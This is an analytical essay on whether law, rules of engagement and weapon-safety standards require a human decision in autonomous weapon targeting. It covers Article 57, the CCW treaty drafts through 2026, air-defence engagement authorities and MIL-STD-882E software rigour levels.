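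The ICRC may be able to answer this objection because it treats the attack as beginning at activation. Suppose a commander has good evidence that every truck in a stretch of closed desert is an enemy launcher and will remain so for the next hour. The commander has arguably verified the targets, even though nobody knows which truck the weapon will hit. Sari could reply that the commander has verified only a prediction, which would turn out wrong if a water lorry drove in forty minutes later. In the desert that risk is small, and the disagreement is largely about what "verified" means.

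On the road with civilian lorries, no commander can foresee that every truck matching the profile will be a launcher, so the ICRC's approach forbids the mission unless a person identifies each target. Sari would ask how well the weapon tells launchers from lorries, and whether a person could feasibly do better. With a working video link and a few minutes to spare, Sari's test would probably also require an operator. But if the software were demonstrably better than the operator, Sari would allow it to finish the verification, while the ICRC would still require a person.

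### Whether the law says who must decide

Several lawyers agree with Sari that Article 57 prescribes tasks without reserving them for people. William Boothby, a specialist in targeting law, calls the provision "agnostic" about whether a human being or some other entity takes the precautions. Mustafa Can Sati, whose doctoral thesis Sari quotes, writes that the article "requires the fulfilment of the tasks it prescribes" but does not specify how. On this view, the law requires a proper check of the truck, whether a person or a machine does it. The person who plans the attack is still responsible for the check, just as a commander is responsible for relying on a scout or a radar.

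Damian Copeland, another legal scholar, points to words in the law that seem to assume a human mind. Additional Protocol I, for example, has rules for cases of "doubt", which a machine does not experience. Sari replies that software can follow such a rule by refusing to attack when its confidence falls below a set level. The programming would then be judged by whether a reasonable commander would accept that level as high enough.

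This reply works only if the confidence score is reliable and covers the right question. A high score for recognising a launcher does not rule out that its crew is surrendering. Sari's argument from the French text is weaker. The French phrase for "those who plan or decide" is not limited to natural persons, but Sari concedes that the English and Spanish phrases are limited in this way, and all three versions are authentic.

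The law of armed conflict doesn't say who must decide, but it can still require a person in a given attack. Sari concludes that the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target requires operators' involvement, other things being equal, if they can feasibly do part of the verification with more confidence than the machine. Boothby similarly argues that if a crewed mission can meet the duty and an autonomous one cannot, the attacker should send the crew. In 2016 he also thought that autonomous attacks were unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

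Sari would allow a machine to perform all four parts of verification when involving a person would destroy the military advantage. The machine must still be able to verify targets with the required certainty, and the benefit of relying on it must outweigh the likely harm to civilians. Shooting down a missile that leaves the crew six seconds to respond could meet these conditions.

A jammed drone over a busy road is a harder case. Losing the link makes a human check impossible at that moment, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising lorries. If the software isn't good enough at that, the drone must not attack. The planners may also have known that jamming was likely, and could have attacked elsewhere, sent a crewed aircraft or had an operator mark the target earlier.

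A military could try to escape the duty by buying weapons that give operators nothing to check, then calling a human check infeasible. Kimberley Trapp, cited by Sari, counters that states must develop the means to gather information about targets, in proportion to their resources. If Trapp is right, a rich country has less excuse than a poor one for using a drone without a usable camera link.

### What this means for proportionality

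The proportionality rule requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of attacking a particular target. Sari therefore argues that it applies only once there is a target. Destroying a launcher may bring the same military advantage wherever it stands, but the civilian harm depends on who is nearby.

Suppose that the launcher is equally likely to stop at any of ten places. Nine are empty, and the tenth is a fuel station where a strike would kill twenty people, so the average is two deaths. Suppose also that the commander considers two deaths acceptable for destroying the launcher but twenty excessive. Neither side in this debate would allow the commander to approve the mission based on the average. The ICRC requires an assessment of every possible strike before activation, so the commander would have to exclude the fuel station or cancel the mission. Sari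 requires an assessment of the actual strike after the weapon has found the launcher.

Sari describes three ways to make that later assessment:

- The weapon sends its sensor data to a person, who makes the judgment. This slows the attack and requires a working link.
- The weapon makes the judgment itself. Sari reports near universal agreement that AI is not yet capable of this, because it means weighing lives against military advantage in a particular context.
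- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so the judgment never arises. Such a weapon would be much less useful.

Breaking off an attack is the easiest of these to program, but the weapon must first detect the people, who may be hidden under the roof of a fuel station. Civilian objects are harder to avoid than civilians. A weapon programmed never to risk damaging a lorry, wall or shop would seldom attack anything on a busy road.

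Proportionality is a stronger legal reason than identification for keeping a person close to weapon release. Software may one day recognise launchers better than people do, but that ability would not settle how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify. That judgment is part of the decision to attack, so a rule that reserved only identification for a person would not cover it. A person who pressed the release button without seeing the fuel station would not be making that judgment either.

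### The verbs in the treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Much of the argument was about a few verbs, and Sari traces how they changed from draft to draft.

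| Draft | What the weapon can do without human intervention | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target", or support these tasks | Could include systems that only help |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | A weapon counts even if a person does the identifying or the selecting |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Identification is part of selection |
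| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | The weapon must be able to do all three |

The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) carries the usual warning that no part has reached consensus until every part has. The three verbs matter because the text covers only weapons that perform all three functions. If software finds a truck, labels it a launcher and proposes an attack, and an operator accepts within a second, a government could argue that the operator selected the target. States that wanted a broad text feared this loophole, while others feared that a broad text would cover weapons that forces already use lawfully, such as homing missiles.

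"Identify" is also ambiguous. Sari finds at least five meanings in the talks, including detecting an object, matching it to a stored profile, recognising a target that an operator has already chosen, and deciding that the law permits an attack on it. Most homing missiles identify targets in the sense of detecting them, but hardly any weapon makes the legal decision. Sari would go back to "select and engage" and let selection include identification, because people and machines each do some of both.

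The draft also gained two clarifications. Since December 2025, it has said that a weapon can still meet the description if people set the profile of its targets. Under a sentence added in March 2026 and reworded by June, a weapon falls outside the description if the people responsible for the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". In September the chair explained, according to the United Nations transcript, that a specific group means one that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. A category within which the machine chooses does not count. This resembles the American directive's "specific target group" and leaves open the same question about tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

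The June text is less definite about what people must do. It calls for an appropriate level of human judgment and control, which it says does not mean constant direct control. Another passage requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean that a person must make the assessment, which would support the ICRC's position, or only that a person must answer for it. The chair's commentary does not settle which reading is correct.

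### The 2026 review conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The next step depended on the convention's review conference in November.

Austria, Brazil and five other states wanted experts to negotiate a new protocol within a year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A Peruvian ambassador proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations on an instrument, and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons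 treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

That majority could not decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus. Jurist reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead told the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

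Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, so the United States and Russia could let others adopt one and stay outside. If the experts keep the passage on human assessment and make clear that a person must make the assessment, the protocol would require the states that join to reserve for humans a judgment that Article 57 does not expressly assign to a person.

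## What rules of engagement and command authority reserve for people

A commander can reserve a decision for a person by issuing an order, even if no treaty requires it. Rules of engagement are orders of this kind.

### Orders that can be stricter than the law

Rules of engagement can add to the law's restrictions but cannot relax them. For example, the law accepts some harm to civilians if it is not excessive, but a government may order its forces to call off any attack that would harm a civilian. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers model rules that any country can choose from and adapt. It explains that real rules combine political guidance, the needs of the mission and the law. Some countries treat them as binding orders and others as guidance.

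The US secretary of defense approves the country's standing rules, and commanders at every level may add their own. These can be stricter than their superiors' rules but cannot permit anything those rules forbid. In the Sanremo system, if no rule covers an action, the force must assume that it may not take it, except in self-defence. Software that follows such rules would need the same default and would hold fire unless a rule allowed the shot.

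Rules of engagement can change between phases of a campaign or within a day. A higher commander can also "retain" a rule, which then has no effect until that commander activates it for a single case, a period or an area. Retaining a rule is the standard way to reserve a decision for a particular person, and it suits the changing mandate that QinetiQ's Jon Platts expected for uncrewed aircraft.

The policy behind the rules also changes. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reported that the whole US Department of Defense had received orders on reducing civilian harm. Less than three years later, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that no American delegation would attend talks at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although the United States had co-founded the effort.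 This absence does not show that any drone crew's orders have changed, but those orders could become looser without any change in the law, and the public might not find out.

Governments classify most rules of engagement for real operations. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) prints unclassified extracts from the American standing rules, and published doctrine explains how the system works. An outsider can therefore learn what kinds of decision the rules can reserve for people, but usually not which decisions a particular crew has to make.

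### Positive identification

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines positive identification as recognition gained by observing and analysing a target's characteristics. It must provide "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective, and it has two components, function and location. An operator who knows only that a launcher is somewhere on the road lacks the second. A track swap leaves the operator with a precise location but the wrong function.

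The definition does not set a percentage for reasonable certainty or require a person to do the recognising. The methods it lists include visual recognition, electronic signals, coded radio replies from friendly aircraft, and recognition of a target from its radar return. Machines produce much of this evidence. Positive identification is therefore a standard of proof, and a commander who wants a person to apply it must add that requirement to the order.

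Cole and colleagues' model rules let a commander choose whether targets must be identified by sight, by sight plus a set number of other means, or by other means alone. The other means include thermal imaging, cameras, intercepted signals, information from a data link, and a track's origin and behaviour. The commander can also ban the use of information from a particular source.

In this menu, "visual" covers binoculars, telescopes and periscopes, while electronic cameras and thermal sensors are separate items. Read literally, a rule that requires visual identification would stop a drone from attacking the launcher unless somebody nearby could see the truck. A commander who wants an operator to look at the drone's live picture should write that requirement into the rule.

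A rule that requires two kinds of evidence can fail when both come from the same mistake. Suppose the rule accepts a track's origin as one kind of evidence and data-link information as another. The radar aircraft's software swaps the launcher's track with a lorry's, and the data link passes the wrong label to the armed aircraft. The lorry now meets both requirements. A better rule would require at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on the track, such as a fresh image.

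The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) lists maintaining positive identification of a target among the difficulties of fighting in towns, where a truck can disappear behind a building and a different one can come out.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Once the proper authority has declared an enemy army hostile, its launchers are targets because they belong to that army. The operator has to identify a launcher but need not wait for it to do anything threatening. In a crisis before war, or on a peacekeeping mission, there may be no such declaration. Forces may then have to rely on self-defence, which requires a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). Under the American standing rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against either.

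Cole and colleagues write that hostile intent requires both a capability and an intention. Whoever judges it must reasonably believe, from everything known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Possible signs include aiming a weapon, coming within firing range, illuminating a target with radar or a laser, and ignoring warnings. If there is time, forces can test the other side's intent by questioning it over the radio, changing course to see whether it follows, or firing warning shots. Cole and colleagues add that no checklist of signs is conclusive.

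A finding of hostile intent also removes other restrictions. Cole and colleagues note that when commands set stricter limits on civilian harm than the law does, those limits generally apply to planned missions and not to self-defence. Software allowed to declare hostile intent could therefore remove the limits its commander set. This is a strong reason to reserve the judgment for a person when there is time for a person to make it.

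An uncrewed aircraft has no crew to defend, so its use of force in self-defence would normally protect someone else. American doctrine extends self-defence to other US forces nearby and to anyone else named in the mission's rules. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, the operator's authority to attack it in self-defence could depend on whether those rules include the town's residents.

### Approval levels and target lists

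NATO calls the power to approve an attack "target engagement authority". A commander who holds it may be able to delegate it further, depending on the type of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The more harm the staff expect, the more senior the approver may have to be. Some sensitive targets need review at NATO's strategic level or by a national government.

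Suppose that a mission commander may approve an attack on the launcher if no civilian casualties are expected, and that the joint force commander must make the decision if any are. Software estimates zero casualties from the drone's images because a roof hides the families at the fuel station, so the joint force commander never hears about the attack. The software's estimate determines who is asked for approval, so it needs checking even if a person approves every attack.

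Commanders can also set absolute limits. Cole and colleagues give examples such as forbidding any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, or any attack that would probably kill children or more than a stated number of people. A commander may also order forces to disable a target instead of destroying it.

Two lists add further limits. A no-strike list names objects that law or policy protects, such as hospitals. A restricted target list names lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as at night or without damaging a neighbouring dam. Each restriction must specify what it forbids, how long it lasts and who may lift it. A list of places can protect the fuel station but not a moving lorry.

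### Separate powers to identify and to engage

Air defence doctrine divides authority over an attack more finely than most targeting rules do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American manual for air and missile defence, distinguishes three powers:

- **Identification authority** is the power to label a contact, for example as friendly or hostile.
- **Commit authority** is the power to prepare for an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept.
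- **Engagement authority** is the power to order the attack itself.

Different people can hold the authority to commit fighters and the authority to engage a target. A commander might let a local headquarters send up fighters but keep engagement authority, so that a junior officer does not accidentally escalate a conflict. The manual treats the engagement as a separate decision even when the same unit may both commit and engage.

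The level of command that decides also depends on the target. In the manual's example, small short-range units may decide to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide to engage ballistic missiles. Authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. A ballistic missile leaves little time to decide and has nobody aboard, whereas a supposed enemy aircraft may turn out to be carrying a friendly crew or airline passengers.

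A commander answers for the identification policy, but no person need judge each contact. Aegis warships, aircraft carriers and Patriot batteries can identify contacts automatically, with what the Joint Chiefs' manual calls "no man in the loop". The manual warns that automatic identification can lead forces to shoot at friends or civilians, or to spare an enemy. Operators can also apply one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, a method the manual compares to "guilt by association". The Joint Chiefs reissued the manual in 2023, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes a one-word change in how it defines combat identification.

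Headquarters can control a missile battery in two ways. Under centralised control, the battery asks permission to engage each target. Under decentralised control, the battery engages targets without asking, while headquarters watches and steps in when necessary. If the battery loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility and follows the existing rules and the last orders received. The manual calls this "autonomous operations", but it still depends on having a person at the battery, so it doesn't work for a drone that loses its link with nobody on board.

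### Free, tight and hold

Air defence commanders also issue weapons control orders, which change what somebody must establish before firing.

| Order | What the operator must establish | An aircraft that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | That no one has positively identified the target as friendly | Open to attack |
| Weapons tight | That the target is hostile under the current rules | Not open to attack |
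| Weapons hold | That the shot is in self-defence, or that the proper authority has ordered it | Not open to attack without one of these |

Suppose a radar shows twelve aircraft, of which four are friendly, three are hostile and five are unidentified. Under "free", the operator may attack the eight that are not known to be friendly. Under "tight", which is the normal setting, the operator may attack only the three hostile ones. Under "hold", the operator may attack an aircraft only if it threatens the unit or a higher authority orders the shot. One of the five unidentified aircraft could be an airliner with a broken transponder. "Free" does not suspend the legal duty to verify targets, so a commander needs good reason to believe that no civilians are flying there.

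A machine also needs different abilities under each order. Its performance depends on how well it recognises friends under "free" and enemies under "tight". Under "hold" it must either receive an order to fire or judge whether an attack is under way. A system that performed well in tests under "tight" could therefore be dangerous under "free" with the same software.

Further orders apply once shooting has begun. "Cease engagement" stops new shots at a target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if technically possible. A person supervising a weapon needs to know which of these orders can be carried out with it.

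### The launcher under two sets of rules

The two sets of rules below are invented, but most of their parts come from the Sanremo menu. In both, higher authority has declared the enemy army hostile, so the operator does not have to judge the launcher crew's intent.

The permissive rules allow attacks on enemy launchers anywhere in the area. Any two kinds of evidence are enough to identify a target, and a track's history can be one of them. The operator may approve any lawful attack.

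Under the strict rules, the operator must recognise the launcher in a live picture no more than 30 seconds before release, and a track's history doesn't count as recognition. The operator may approve an attack only if no civilian harm is likely. Otherwise the request goes to the force commander. The operator must also give the release command.

| Decision | Permissive rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
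| Track association | Software | Software |
| Target identification | Software, if two kinds of evidence agree | Operator |
| Check against the no-strike list | Software | Software |
| Attack with no expected civilian harm | Operator | Operator |
| Attack with expected civilian harm | Operator | Force commander |
| Weapon release | Software, once the operator has approved the attack | Operator |

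The launcher and a lorry then meet at a junction, and the software swaps their tracks. The launcher's history is now attached to the lorry, and under the permissive rules it counts as one of the two kinds of evidence. A blurred thermal image of a truck of the right size could supply the other. The operator approves an attack on something labelled "launcher" and may never look at it. Under the strict rules, the operator has to look, and so has a chance to see that it is a lorry. Nobody approves the track association under either set of rules, but the attack depends on it much less under the strict rules.

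Under the strict rules, if the real launcher stops at the fuel station for three minutes and the force commander takes four to answer, the launcher drives away and may fire on a town. The permissive rules would let the operator weigh the danger to the families at once, but they leave the hardest judgment of the mission to the person with the least time and perhaps the narrowest view of the situation.

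### Rules that a machine can check

Some of these rules are easy to implement in software. The Joint Chiefs mention rules that forbid firing across an international border or at targets beyond visual range. A computer can check a position against a boundary thousands of times an hour, but the check is unreliable if the position is wrong.

Cole and colleagues' model checklist for attacks shows where this stops working. Its questions are mostly yes-or-no, so it looks like a program, but answering several of them requires judgment.

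| Question | What software can do | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | Search the lists | Whether the entries are still correct |
| Does the target contribute to the enemy's military action? | Match it to an approved type | Whether this object still does so |
| Do the orders allow collateral damage? | Compare an estimate with the limit | Whether the estimate has missed anyone |
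| Have the attackers taken all feasible precautions? | Confirm that they took the listed steps | Whether they could have done more |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Estimate the harm | Whether the military advantage justifies it |

The easiest rules to program are mostly prohibitions. Software can block an attack because the target is over the border, the approval has expired or a hospital is too close. An attack that passes all these tests may still be wrong, because they don't answer the questions that need judgment. It is therefore easier to justify letting a machine block an attack than letting it approve one. BAE Systems' separate layer of fixed logic could work this way.

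### Whether intent can be formalised

One argument for letting software judge hostile intent is that a ship's officers already infer it from range, speed, course, radar signals and unanswered warnings, all of which a computer can measure. Doctrine already turns some of this into rules. Under what the Joint Chiefs call procedural identification, operators may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the rules of the airspace and nobody has positively identified it. Software would also apply the same test every time, and would not misread a climbing airliner as a descending one, as some of the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

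The opposing argument is that the same behaviour means different things in different circumstances. Suppose that 90 per cent of attacking aircraft show a certain set of signs, and that 2 per cent of innocent ones do too, perhaps because a radio has failed. If p is the share of approaching aircraft that are attackers, the chance that an aircraft showing the signs is attacking is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p)).

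The result is about 31 per cent if one approaching aircraft in a hundred is an attacker, and about 83 per cent if one in ten is. The radar picture is the same in both cases. Only p, the proportion of attackers, differs, and it depends on intelligence, politics and recent events.

Formalisation would work reasonably well for a ship in closed waters, where few innocent aircraft should appear, if a commander set p and updated it every morning. But the commander would then be supplying much of the judgment in advance, and p could be out of date within hours. An enemy who learned the formula could also stay just below its threshold, or cause the machine to shoot at somebody else.

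On the road the formula would do worse, because innocent drivers have many reasons to speed up, turn round or ignore a signal from an aircraft they may not have noticed. A truck raising its launch tube is a much clearer sign, and a commander could reasonably program the software to alert the operator when it detects one. If the software mistakes a crane for a launch tube, the operator loses a few seconds, but software that was also allowed to fire would kill the crane's driver.

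## Why weapon safety clearance favours a human decision at release

The law and rules of engagement govern whether forces may attack a target. Safety clearance addresses the risk that a weapon will arm, fire or fall when or where nobody intended. For example, a missile that accidentally launches while a mechanic is standing in front of it endangers the mechanic even if the planned target is lawful.

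Weapon safety and targeting overlap when a weapon works as designed but hits the wrong object. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which sets out safety principles for uncrewed systems, counts both inadvertent release and firing on unintended targets as mishaps. Safety engineers are therefore concerned with both a short circuit that releases a bomb and a track swap that sends a missile into a lorry. Requiring a person's consent at release protects much better against the short circuit than against the track swap.

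### Who grants clearance

Each American service has its own weapon safety review board. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) lists the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board. A safety data package is the file of evidence that reviewers examine. The Department of the Air Force (2025) clarified in November what its board does and added a way to get a review for urgent needs.

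Safety clearance applies only to a stated use. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, explains that the US Army certifies equipment as safe for soldiers who use it as intended and where intended. For example, a finding that a drone is safe enough to use over empty desert doesn't apply to using it over a busy road.

In Britain, the team that buys a weapon has to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the weapon is safe enough for its stated use. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates military aircraft, and a separate regulator covers ordnance, munitions and explosives. The MAA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) gives guidance on AI that directly influences an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The Ministry of Defence's general AI rules,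 *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, also cover software further removed from weapon release, such as software that detects, recognises and identifies objects for surveillance.

### How MIL-STD-882E rates software

American programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list the hazards, assess each one, reduce the risk and check that the reduction works. A designated official must then accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. The standard sorts hazards by the harm they could do, including environmental harm, which the table leaves out.

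| Severity | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | A lesser injury, or a loss below $100,000 |

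Engineers assess hardware risk by combining severity with probability. They can test a few hundred bomb-rack latches and measure how often one slips. Software doesn't wear out, and a fault in it may stay hidden until particular conditions arise. MIL-STD-882E calls the probability of failure of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, so it uses the software's degree of control in place of probability. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this as a unique feature of the standard.

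The next table gives the level of rigour for each combination of software control category and hazard severity. Level 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no assured way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
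| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate controller must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 drops the code analysis, and level 3 also drops the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety testing, and level 5 requires nothing further.

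A programme that skips this work has to record the gap as a risk, which is high at level 1, serious at level 2, medium at level 3 and low at level 4. Some analysts are stricter and typically assume that software will always fail unless someone has supplied an analysis showing otherwise, according to 2018 conference slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

These tables come from the 2012 edition. The department amended it in September 2023, mainly to address civilian harm. Hales (2023) lists the changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, and none affects the software tables. The changes do make the overlap with targeting more explicit, because under the policy behind them, safety reviews should consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working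 group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A revised edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a senior standards council approved.

### The release decision, worked twice

Suppose the aircraft's software decides when to release the missile and sends the command itself. A wrong release could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. If nothing can reliably catch a fault in time, the software is in category 1 and needs level 1 rigour.

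Giving the operator a stop button may move the software to category 2, if the operator has time to use it and an independent way to detect the fault. But for a weapon that can kill, the severity is "catastrophic", and the table requires level 1 there for both categories 1 and 2. Putting a person on the loop therefore doesn't reduce the work the programme has to do.

Now suppose the software only proposes a release, and the operator must press a separate switch before power reaches the release circuit. If the other safeguards are also in place, the software moves to category 3 and level 2. The programme then no longer has to analyse the software's code, and unfinished work counts as a serious risk instead of a high one.

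On paper, that reduces the work only slightly. The reduction matters more for an image classifier, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that engineers cannot read like ordinary code. The programme also has new work to do, because the switch, the radio link and the software that carries the consent command now matter a great deal. But these parts are small and conventional, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test a classifier.

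The standard doesn't require the separate controller to be a person. It uses the term "control entity", which the 2021 guide defines as either a human or authorised software. A program like BAE Systems' layer of fixed logic could hold back the power. It would react at once and need no radio link, but it could miss dangers that nobody had programmed it to check. The method therefore favours a separate decision at release, which either a person or software could make.

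### Software that only informs the operator

Track association and identification software probably does not belong in category 4, even though it only puts tracks and labels on a screen. Category 4 would mean level 3 for a catastrophic hazard. But that category covers "safety-related" information, and the standard reserves that term for marginal and negligible harm. Information that an operator uses to make a safety-critical decision belongs in category 3 if the system also has several independent ways to catch an error.

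| Arrangement in the launcher hunt | Likely category | Level of rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Software labels the truck; operator also has a fresh image and other independent checks | 3 | 2 |
| Software labels the truck; operator sees only the label | Hard to justify 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Software's label triggers release without a person | 1 | 1 |
| Software sorts tracks for a map that nobody uses for attacks | 4 or 5 | 3 to 5 |

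The same association program can therefore appear in any of these rows. As under the two sets of rules of engagement, an operator can catch a swap only with a fresh image or other evidence that doesn't depend on the track. A safety team that calls the program "influential" just because it can't fire a weapon would test it too little. MIL-STD-882E gives engineers a reason to ask what the operator would see after a swap, though it doesn't require anyone to approve each association.

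### Arming, control and lost links

The 2021 guide turns the idea of separate consent into design principles. One command should arm the weapon and another should fire it, each given by a separate deliberate action. The weapon should accept the commands only in the right order, and they should not both originate on the aircraft that carries it. Power should stay disconnected from the firing circuit until somebody intends to fire, and AI should have no control over that circuit. At least two independent safety features should each be able to prevent a release.

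An uncrewed aircraft should also obey only an authorised controller, and only one at a time. When one operator hands over to another, the first keeps control until the second has confirmed receiving everything needed to fly the aircraft. This makes it clear whose approval counts during mid-air handovers like QinetiQ's.

If the link fails unexpectedly, the control station should alert the operator and the aircraft should go to a safe state after a set time. The aircraft should not pick new targets, as the directive already requires of semi-autonomous weapons, and any earlier selection should expire after a time that suits the mission. In one of the guide's examples, an operator orders a drone to fire just before the link fails. When the link returns, the drone should revert to its planned state. Otherwise it could carry out a two-minute-old command meant for a launcher and send a missile towards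 a lorry.

These principles are recommendations. A programme can depart from them if it records its reasons and the appropriate official accepts the risk. The guide's rule on consent is also looser than it first looks:

- A person consents to the release; or
- authorised software consents, using criteria that an operator has set or checked.

The guide gives preference to human control, but it allows the launch of the aircraft to count as authorisation to fire. A commander who sends an aircraft to search a road for an hour could satisfy the rule without seeing the truck. The guide is still stricter than its 2007 predecessor. A 2015 presentation published by NDIA objected that the older guide let autonomous systems take over any function and did not ensure a human in the loop at any level.

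### Why learned classifiers are hard to clear

Conventional safety work checks software against a specification. A classifier that recognises launchers is trained on labelled pictures, so its designers never write down a full set of rules for what a launcher looks like. Engineers can specify how often the classifier should be right, but not every combination of angle, mud, shadow and camouflage netting under which it should identify a launcher.

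The conditions also change. The guide warns that unknown shifts in the data can make a learned model fail, and that testers may miss biases they don't know about. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on sand and every lorry on tarmac, the classifier could score well by recognising the ground, and then mark lorries as launchers when they drove onto sand.

Learning in the field would make clearance even harder, because each change to the software's decision logic means it must be validated again. Two initially identical drones could also start to behave differently. Under the guide, a drone could store what it has learned, but could not act on it in ways that affect safety until engineers had validated the change.

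One of its suggestions is to set confidence boundaries for the model, reject any prediction outside them and pass the decision to the operator. This works for a blurred picture, but less well when the classifier is confidently wrong.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can meet the objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for civil aviation software, at level D using conventional methods. Levels run from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, and releasing a weapon is much closer to A than to D.

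### What 3,000 successful trials show

If nobody can specify the classifier fully, the alternative is to test it many times. Suppose that it faces 3,000 trials, each with a truck that it must not mark as a launcher, and makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3000.

A classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 0.999^3000, or about 0.0497, chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Passing the test therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. For any test without failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

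MIL-STD-882E generally treats a mishap as "improbable" if its chance is below one in a million. By the same approximation, showing that by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the mission. Three thousand video frames of the same ten lorries amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If only 30 of the trials took place in fog, and none of those failed, they support only the claim that the failure rate in fog is below about 1 in 10. A commander who sends the aircraft out in fog should use that figure.

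*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) criticises MIL-STD-882E for omitting tests of this kind. The standard's rigour levels specify how much work engineers must do on software, but completing that work doesn't establish a failure rate or the confidence in it. This is a reasonable objection, because a development team could complete every task at level 1 and still be unable to tell a commander how often the classifier mistakes lorries for launchers. However, an error rate from unrealistic trials could mislead the commander more than having none.

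### Assurance guidance from 2025 and 2026

Safety offices have known for some time that their rules fit AI poorly. A 2023 presentation published by NDIA noted that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. Mutuel wrote in 2024 that current safety requirements were "likely not adapted" to AI, and that an Army safety office was revising its criteria for software control and rigour. That office expected to handle AI decisions that a person can override, but its expectations did not extend to decisions that nobody can override.

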